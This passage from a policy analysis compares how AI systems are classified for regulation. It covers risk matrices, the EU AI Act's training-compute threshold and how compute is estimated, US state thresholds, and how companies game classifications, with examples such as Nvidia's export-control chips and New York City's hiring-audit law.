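For both risks, probability and severity add up to 0.75. If that were true of every risk, every "medium" risk would be smaller than every "low" one, and a regulator would do better to choose its priorities at random. More generally, Cox argues that matrices perform worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. Many AI harms may well follow this pattern, since a chatbot makes small mistakes every day but seldom contributes to a disaster. A matrix works much better where probability and severity tend to rise together.

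Anyone who has trustworthy numbers for probability and severity can multiply them and doesn't need the matrix. Organisations use ratings mainly because they lack such numbers, so Cox's criticism leaves them without an obvious replacement. They can still check whether a class would change if the labels were numbered in another reasonable way, and his criticism gives them a reason to do so. If the class would change, it depends on an arbitrary choice, and the file should go to someone who can look at the system itself.

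### Disagreement that can be located

Defenders of formulas can reply that the CVSS study found so much disagreement because CVSS makes disagreement easy to find. If one panel discusses a flaw and rates it "high" and another rates it "critical", an outsider may never learn why. When two people fill in CVSS inputs, anyone can see, for example, that they agreed on six and differed on attack vector and scope. With this detail, FIRST could replace scope and keep the inputs that worked. If it had known only that experts disagreed, it would not have known what to change. Wunder and colleagues studied version 3.1, so their results don't show whether the replacement made scores more consistent.

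A noise audit could likewise identify the weak questions in Canada's assessment. If teams differed mainly over what counts as a "high" impact on economic interests, the Secretariat could define "high" in dollars or as a share of household income.

Written definitions only help people who read them. In the CVSS study, 57% of participants thought the availability rating covered access to data as well as the system's operation, although the official user guide excludes access to data. Guidance beside each question in an online form would probably reach more people than a separate manual.

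Replacing a rating with a fact can also make answers more consistent without making them better measures of risk. One question in Canada's assessment is what proportion of clients the system will apply to. Two officials would rarely disagree about the answer, but it is 100% for any system that applies to every client, whether the programme has 200 clients or two million.

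## Whether training compute is a good stand-in for risk

Security professionals gave different CVSS scores to the same flaw because they had to interpret each input. A regulator can avoid most of this disagreement by classifying AI models on one quantity that engineers can calculate. The EU does this for the most advanced general-purpose models using training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

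### The EU's 10^25 presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

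Someone first has to decide whether the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a lower threshold for this, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only a guide, and the Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. The EU's mechanical compute rule therefore still depends on a judgment about what a model can do.

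A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. This override is much stricter than the one in Article 6(3), where the provider of a hiring tool decides for itself that an exception applies.

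The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. The annex doesn't weight these criteria, so designation relies on expert judgment. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

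*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this power on a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that its unusual inputs and outputs help justify designation. A threshold based on large language models is a poor guide to the risk of a specialised model that needs less compute to become dangerous.

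Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published that list, any designation or any decision on a rebuttal, so outsiders cannot tell how often providers contest the presumption or whether the Commission's exceptions improve on it.

### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers:

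training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token (a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

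| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Presumed systemic-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Larger model | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Model with 400 billion parameters that uses a tenth of them at a time | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The second row matches Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The third row describes a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Such a model can have almost as many parameters as the larger model and still need about a tenth of the compute.

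A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But few models will be that close to the threshold, and two engineers with the same training records should disagree far less than two people judging whether an impact on economic interests is "high".

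### What counts as training compute

The larger difficulty is deciding which operations to count. As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments that only taught its staff something
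- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

Suppose a company uses a teacher model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The teacher has 400 billion parameters and generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including that data, which takes another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although the student may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

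Counting the teacher's training compute as well would cause the opposite problem, because it would put every student of that teacher above the threshold, even a tiny model that only suggests replies to text messages. Compute does not measure how much ability passed from teacher to student, so either way of counting will misclassify some students.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the modifying company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is too. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

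Most modifications use far less than a third of the original compute. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold, but the first company stayed below it, and the second would not normally become the provider because it added less than a third of the original compute.

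### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made an early and influential case that compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. They argue that it correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it.

The main practical advantage of training compute is that regulators can use it to classify a model before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. A regulator that waits for test results cannot ask for precautions during training, when someone could already steal the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold places the duties mainly on companies that can afford them.

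The link between training compute and general capability is well established. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. Compute also partly predicts average performance across many tasks.

Much of this evidence comes from the same circle of researchers, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2025 study. But the later study is considerably more cautious, warning that the correlation between compute and capability has weakened and that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood.

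### The case against, and newer evidence

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Her objection covers both the link between compute and capability and the separate link between capability and harm.

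The first link is easier to test. The research group Epoch AI fitted curves relating training compute to benchmark scores. It then left out models whose compute it knew and tried to estimate their compute from their scores alone.

| Model | Actual training FLOP | FLOP its scores suggested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
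| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small when comparing models whose compute differs a thousandfold, but large near a threshold. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were below the EU threshold, but their scores suggested they were above it.

Developers can also improve a model while using less compute. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 that Inflection reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch nevertheless listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it assumed that a better model must have used at least as much compute. Its estimate for GPT-4 is imprecise, so the real figure for Inflection-2.5 could be above or below 10^25.

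Reasoning at run time weakens the link further, because a model can produce better answers by doing more work on each question. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and a program can check the answers, its chance of finding a solution rises to 89%, with no extra training. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their scores.

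*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute at run time. These figures illustrate the possible size of the problem and are not measurements. The paper also found that the compute thresholds in the EU, a revoked US order and the UK's emerging code all exclude run-time compute.

Developers have also changed how they use their training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages of training, mostly to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues warn that compute would stop working as an early indicator if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them in these later stages with little compute. They saw no sign in 2025 that this was replacing the growth in large training runs.

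Harm often depends on one ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Training compute predicts single abilities poorly, even when it predicts average ability well, and ability predicts harm even less reliably. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that compute leaves out how companies distribute a model and how people use it. A capable model that only a few researchers can use may do less harm than a weaker one in a chatbot with 100 million users.

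Suppose compute has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.4 with harm. If compute affects harm only through capability, its correlation with harm is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Nobody has measured the correlation between capability and harm for AI models, because the outcome records do not exist. The research therefore supports compute as a rough measure of general capability, but provides little evidence about whether models above a compute threshold do more harm.

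Training compute may still be good enough for a first screen, even if it is a rough measure of risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The EU rule is partly a screen, since many of the systemic-risk duties consist of further testing. But a capable model below the threshold avoids those duties unless someone notices it and the Commission designates it.

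### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list stops at mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Epoch rated its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33. Developers know how much compute they used, but outsiders often have to estimate it. They sometimes do this from benchmark scores, and those estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

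The largest models now also use far more training compute than the threshold. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

The Act fixes the line at 10^25 but defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models of the day. A new model just above the line may be far less capable than those models, which gives its provider a good argument for rebuttal. Rebuttals are meant to be exceptional, but more providers should be able to make this argument each year that the line stays where it is.

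### The US lines and their revenue tests

US lawmakers have mostly chosen 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI used that number for its reporting duties until his successor revoked the order. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, known as SB 53, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

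New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, including some that the EU's method of counting compute leaves out. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test.

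Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One has $2 billion in revenue, and the other is a well-funded start-up with $50 million in revenue. The EU presumes that both models pose systemic risk. California law treats both companies as developers of frontier models but places the heaviest duties only on the larger one. The revenue test protects small firms from costs they may struggle to pay, but it is a poor measure of danger because the start-up's model could be just as capable.

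*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published before the state's law passed, advised against using compute alone. It also treated generic thresholds based on the developer as undesirable. Revenue is a fact about the developer, so adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold makes the rule depend less on compute but not much more on what the model can do.

### Proposals to move or replace the EU threshold

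Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. In the official text as amended to July 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the training compute threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on perhaps the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also describe a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch's list gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of its 33 models, and the table shows how many of those 25 each threshold would cover.

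| Threshold | FLOP | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU line, counting models exactly on it | 10^25 | 25 |
| A tenth of Grok-3's compute | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| Proposed EU line | 10^26 | 2 |

Even the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with alternative scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the number manageable, but a company could not be sure of its model's class in advance, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold.

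Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold. After three years, a regulator that wants to cover every model as capable as one originally trained with 10^25 operations would have to lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10^24. A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^26. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it. But if a model could help someone make a weapon in 2023, the release of a more powerful model in 2026 does not make the older one safe, although society may have developed better defences by then.

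Another option is to measure capability directly. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from varied benchmarks into a simple measure. This would capture gains from better data, distillation and, if the tests allow it, reasoning at run time. It would also treat different designs more fairly. The regulation think tank CERRE (2025) criticises thresholds based on compute alone as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that the law should not favour one technical method over another.

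Benchmarks require more judgment than compute does, because someone has to choose the tests and decide which score is high enough. They also become less informative as models approach full marks. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now because it is easy to track and a better guide to capability than the amount of training data. It also asks for a capability-based option, but says that relying fully on benchmarks would provide too little legal certainty.

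The Commission could use both compute estimates and tests, since each works best at a different time. A compute estimate made before training could trigger notification and basic security requirements. Once the model exists, the Commission could use test results to decide whether it stays in the systemic-risk class. It could also run cheaper tests on models below the compute threshold that do unusually well for their compute, and add those with dangerous abilities to the class.

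## Which method is easier to game

A developer whose model is just above a compute threshold has a reason to get below it, as does a provider whose system is just inside a high-risk class. Either company can make its product safer, or it can game the classification by changing only what the regulator measures or reads, leaving the risk unchanged. Developers can game both formulas and expert panels, though by different means.

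### A simple model of gaming

A developer gains by changing a measured feature whenever the change costs less than the duties it avoids. Suppose systems that score 60 or more out of 100 are classed as high-risk, the duties for that class cost €250,000, and a developer can lower a system's score by one point for €10,000 without making it any safer. Lowering a score from 70 to just below 60 costs about €100,000 and avoids €250,000 in duties. Developers would save money by moving any system that scores between 60 and 85 out of the class. If the duties cost €500,000, they would save money even on a system that scores 100.

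The regulator could lower the line to 35. Providers of systems scoring between 35 and 60 would then move them below it, while systems above 60 would stay in the class because their scores would have to fall by more than 25 points. The class would contain the systems the regulator wanted in it, but those providers would spend up to €250,000 each on changes that make nobody safer. This also assumes that every provider faces the same costs. If costs differ, a system's classification would depend partly on how cheaply its provider can change the score.

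A risk of punishment reduces gaming. Suppose a developer that is caught pays a fine of €500,000 and then has to meet the duties as well, at a cost of €250,000. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.2 × €750,000, or €150,000. Subtracting that from the €250,000 saved by avoiding the duties leaves €100,000 to spend on changing the score, so only developers of systems within 10 points of the line would do it. If the chance is one in three, the expected penalty equals the saving, so even a free change isn't worth making.

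The €250,000 figure is close to a real estimate. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* quotes a 2021 study for the European Commission, in which Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with 50 employees and one product would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the AI Act. The institute classified 142 of 559 German AI start-ups as high-risk, so many small companies may face similar costs.

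The cost of compliance depends heavily on what a company already has in place. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the think tank that worked on the study, estimates that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system avoids much of this. If its remaining duties cost €50,000, it would gain from gaming the rules only within five points of the line. New firms therefore have the strongest financial reason to game the rules. CEPS's estimates are for the law as the Commission first proposed it, and actual costs may differ.

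Some changes that lower a score are what the legislature hoped for. If the provider of the job-application tool removes the ranking feature and sells only a file converter, applicants face less danger. Keeping the ranking but calling it "preparatory sorting" leaves the danger unchanged. The provider wants to avoid the duties in both cases, so a regulator can't distinguish them by motive and has to ask whether the expected harm fell along with the score.

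### Chips built to fit an export limit

The best-documented case concerns computer chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train AI models. The limits depended on a chip's computing performance and its interconnect bandwidth, or how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800 in place of its restricted A100. The A800 had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to TechYes (2022). An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met "the U.S. Government's clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, as Euronews (2022) reported. Nvidia also made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. The controls had threatened to cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to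 Fortune (2023).

Nvidia followed the rule as written, and the chip's slower connection did partly reduce the capability that worried the government. TechYes cites a report that the A800 would be as good as the A100 for simple tasks but significantly less effective in something like a supercomputer. US officials evidently thought the reduction was too small, because they rewrote the rule a year later.

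The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test, as its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains. The bureau now restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which measures computing performance relative to the chip's size. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that the threshold was also meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips.

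The new limits took effect in November 2023, so the workaround lasted about 13 months. Officials found it easily because they could compare the chip's specifications with the rule.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Nvidia had to redesign a product, but an employer may be able to avoid its duties under New York City's Local Law 144 by describing its hiring process differently. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

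Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that lasted more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a report, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law.

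These counts don't show how many employers are gaming the law. Some may use no covered tool, and others may never have heard of the law or may have sent their notices by email. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. One company told them it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York. That is a real change in how it treats applicants, although its human recruiters may be biased too.

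There is better evidence that employers withhold bad results. The audits report an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and US agencies generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish the audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that two of the 25 companies known to have posted audits later took them down.

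An employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason to keep it private. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

The employer also had little reason to fear detection. The state's chief auditor, the Comptroller, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency.

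According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, so employers that wrongly exempt themselves will probably remain hard to find.

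### Wording the purpose and choosing the probability

Providers do not yet have to meet the EU's high-risk duties. Once the duties apply, a provider could avoid them by changing how it describes its system's intended purpose, since rewriting a brochure is much cheaper than redesigning a chip. For example, a company could sell a tool that ranks job applicants as a "document assistant" and add a line to the terms of service that forbids its use in hiring.

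Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid a high-risk classification merely by stating that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples, marketing or overall presentation promote those uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable.

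This makes gaming more expensive, because a provider that wants the lower class has to give up advertising to recruiters. If recruiters bring in €1 million a year, losing them to save €250,000 makes no sense. But a provider that finds its customers by word of mouth could exclude hiring in every document and still sell to recruiters. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as separate from the intended purpose. An employer that adapts a low-risk system for hiring can itself become the provider in law and take on the duties, but that employer may be a small business that has never heard of the rule.

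Gasiola and colleagues also describe "risk hacking", in which a provider could choose whichever meaning of probability gives the most convenient answer. For example, it could report the chance of harm in a single interaction instead of over a year, or avoid collecting data so that it has no observed harms to count.

Suppose one provider tests its hiring tool on 20 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and finds no bias. Another tests 1,000 pairs and finds bias in 10.

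| | 20 pairs tested | 1,000 pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biased results | 0 | 10 |
| Observed rate | 0% | 1% |
| Highest plausible rate (upper 95% confidence limit) | 14% | 1.7% |

The less-tested tool looks safer by its observed rate, but the thoroughly tested tool looks safer by its upper limit. A regulator that asks for the upper limit therefore gives companies a reason to test more. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which makes it harder for a company to rely only on the one that favors it.

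Risk hacking may matter less for classification than some fear. On the Commission's reading of the Article 6(3) exception, a provider has to show that its system does a certain kind of task and does not have to estimate a probability. Providers have more room for risk hacking later, when they have a duty to estimate and manage a high-risk system's risks.

### Avoiding compute thresholds

Training compute is harder to misrepresent because it leaves records of chips and hours. A developer could still build a capable model while staying below a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, building on another company's work, or using more computation at run time. The official count doesn't fully capture any of these.

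All of these methods also have ordinary commercial uses, so a capable model below a compute threshold is not evidence of evasion. For example, Qwen2.5 72B is slightly under the EU's threshold, but it came out in 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 (European Parliament timeline). A model of that size is also cheaper to run than a larger one. No regulator appears to have published a finding that a developer misreported its compute or limited it to avoid a risk class.

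The largest developers probably have little incentive to game a compute threshold. A company that spends $100 million on a training run would gain little by weakening its main product to save even a few million on compliance. The incentive is stronger for a company that expects to finish 3% over the threshold and could stop training slightly early. A regulator can look for gaming by counting the models on each side of the threshold. If 12 models fell within 10% below it and only two within 10% above, some developers were probably adjusting to it. The regulator could not tell from the count which ones, and stopping early is harmless if the model is no more dangerous than its compute would lead one to expect.

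### How developers can game experts

A panel can notice a change of label that a formula would not catch. But the panel depends on evidence, much of which the company being assessed usually controls. *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that New York's law largely lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave some historical data out of the audit, such as a particular period, if they disclose the omission.

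Leaving out data from part of the year can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women in the first half of a year, and 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women in the second. The impact ratio for women is 0.75 over the whole year but 0.9 for the second half alone. The employer may have a good reason to drop the first half, such as a major update to the tool in June, but an auditor who sees only the second half cannot judge whether the reason is good.

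Gerchick and colleagues found a related problem with missing data. Most published audits showed no ratio below 0.8, but the ratios for many of the tools could have fallen below that, depending on the race and sex of applicants who had not given those details. They also repeat a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or model that gives the best figures, though how often this happens is unknown.

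A provider that can choose its assessor can also exploit noise by commissioning several assessments and submitting only the most favourable. In the earlier example of a points score, an official had about a one-in-five chance of wrongly rating a high-risk hiring tool below the line. At that error rate, the provider's chance of getting a low rating is 49% with three assessors and 67% with five, even if every assessor is honest. Five assessments at €20,000 each cost €100,000, well below the €250,000 the provider would pay to meet the duties. A rule whose inputs are all plain facts gives the same answer each time, so repeating the assessment doesn't help the provider.

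Assessors who depend on their clients for work may not report honestly. *Null Compliance* cites, among its evidence of false reporting, work by Duflo and colleagues (2013), who ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

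The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. It also involved a numerical limit, a mechanical rule that gave the wrong answer because the person supplying the number had a reason to please the client. The same thing could happen to a points score or a capability test in AI regulation. An expert panel's overall judgment might be even easier to influence, because nobody can check it by repeating a measurement.

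Companies can also influence the people who write or apply the standard. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of a covered tool and the law's omission of disability, pregnancy and age. Lobbying over a rule can weaken it for every product at once, but it has to succeed before the rule is final, and public comments leave a record. With a permanent panel, companies can lobby again over each decision, often in private, and panel members may hope to work in the industry later.

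Political scientists call it capture when regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Capture is hard to prove because a lenient decision may instead be correct or careless. The New York agency made only one finding in 32 audits. According to DLA Piper, its staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which points to poor procedure at least as much as to capture.

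The public record contains more examples of gamed rules than of gamed panels, partly because gamed rules are easier to spot. Anyone could compare the A800's 400 gigabytes per second with the A100's 600, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a panel saw selected evidence or went easy on a client. Rules also vary greatly in how easy they are to game. A provider can reword a system's stated purpose in an afternoon, but must build a different model to halve the training compute. A rule based on something difficult to change may be harder to game than a panel, while a rule based on the provider's own description is probably easier to game than a panel that can test the product.

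### Remedies and what they cost in predictability

Using several indicators makes a rule harder to game only if the regulator combines them in the right way. Suppose a developer could get below the threshold on one indicator for €40,000 and on another for €230,000. If a system is high-risk only when it exceeds both thresholds, the developer can avoid the classification for €40,000. If exceeding either threshold is enough, avoiding it costs €270,000, which is more than complying with the duties would cost. The 2023 chip rule used two thresholds in this stricter way.

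A company can still work out its class in advance, but the calculation is longer and the rule catches more harmless products, which is why the US government added an exemption for consumer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes a commenter's complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies might restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed about the difficulty but simplified some of the calculations.

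Anti-avoidance clauses let a regulator look past the wording of a rule to its purpose. Under the 2023 chip rule, chips that are just below the limits but "contravene the original intention of the rule" may fall into a "gray zone", according to a commentary on Mondaq. Sellers must notify the government before exporting certain such chips to China, and the government decides within 25 days whether the export needs a licence. The Commission's test of a provider's overall presentation works similarly. Such clauses cover workarounds that nobody has thought of yet, but a company can't be sure from the numbers alone whether a rule applies to its product. The 25-day limit keeps this uncertainty short, which matters more to a company planning a product than a perfect definition would.

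Audits barely reduce predictability for honest providers, because the class depends on the same criteria whether or not anyone checks. But they work only if the auditors are good. Suppose providers can game a rule for free by changing a description, an authority checks one system in ten, and the duties they avoid would cost €250,000. If the auditors catch every false description, a fine of €2.25 million is enough to make gaming unprofitable. If they catch only one in 17, the fine has to be about €42 million. Better training, or a second reader for each file, may therefore deter more gaming than a higher fine. Authorities could also assign and pay the auditors themselves, as in the Gujarat experiment, but providers could then no longer choose an auditor who knows their product.

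Reclassifying an individual system is faster than rewriting a rule. EU authorities will have the power to do this under Article 80, and the Commission can already designate a model that is below the compute threshold. Reclassification mainly hurts providers that acted in good faith, since a company may set prices and sign contracts on the assumption that its product is not high-risk, then have to meet the duties two years later. A deadline that allows time to comply reduces the damage, but too much notice can defeat the purpose. When companies asked for longer delays before export rules took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that six months' warning in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The power to reclassify also gives companies a reason to lobby whoever holds it.

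Regulators can make gaming riskier by keeping part of the process unpredictable. In the model, a system with 80 points can get below a fixed line at 60 for about €200,000, which is less than the cost of the duties. If the regulator instead draws the line at random between 50 and 70 after the provider has submitted its system, the provider would have to spend €300,000 to reach 50 and be safe. Neither that nor a smaller change would pay on average. But a random line gives up much of what makes a rule attractive, because the provider of a system that honestly scores 62 could not find out its class before building it, and two identical systems might end up in different classes.

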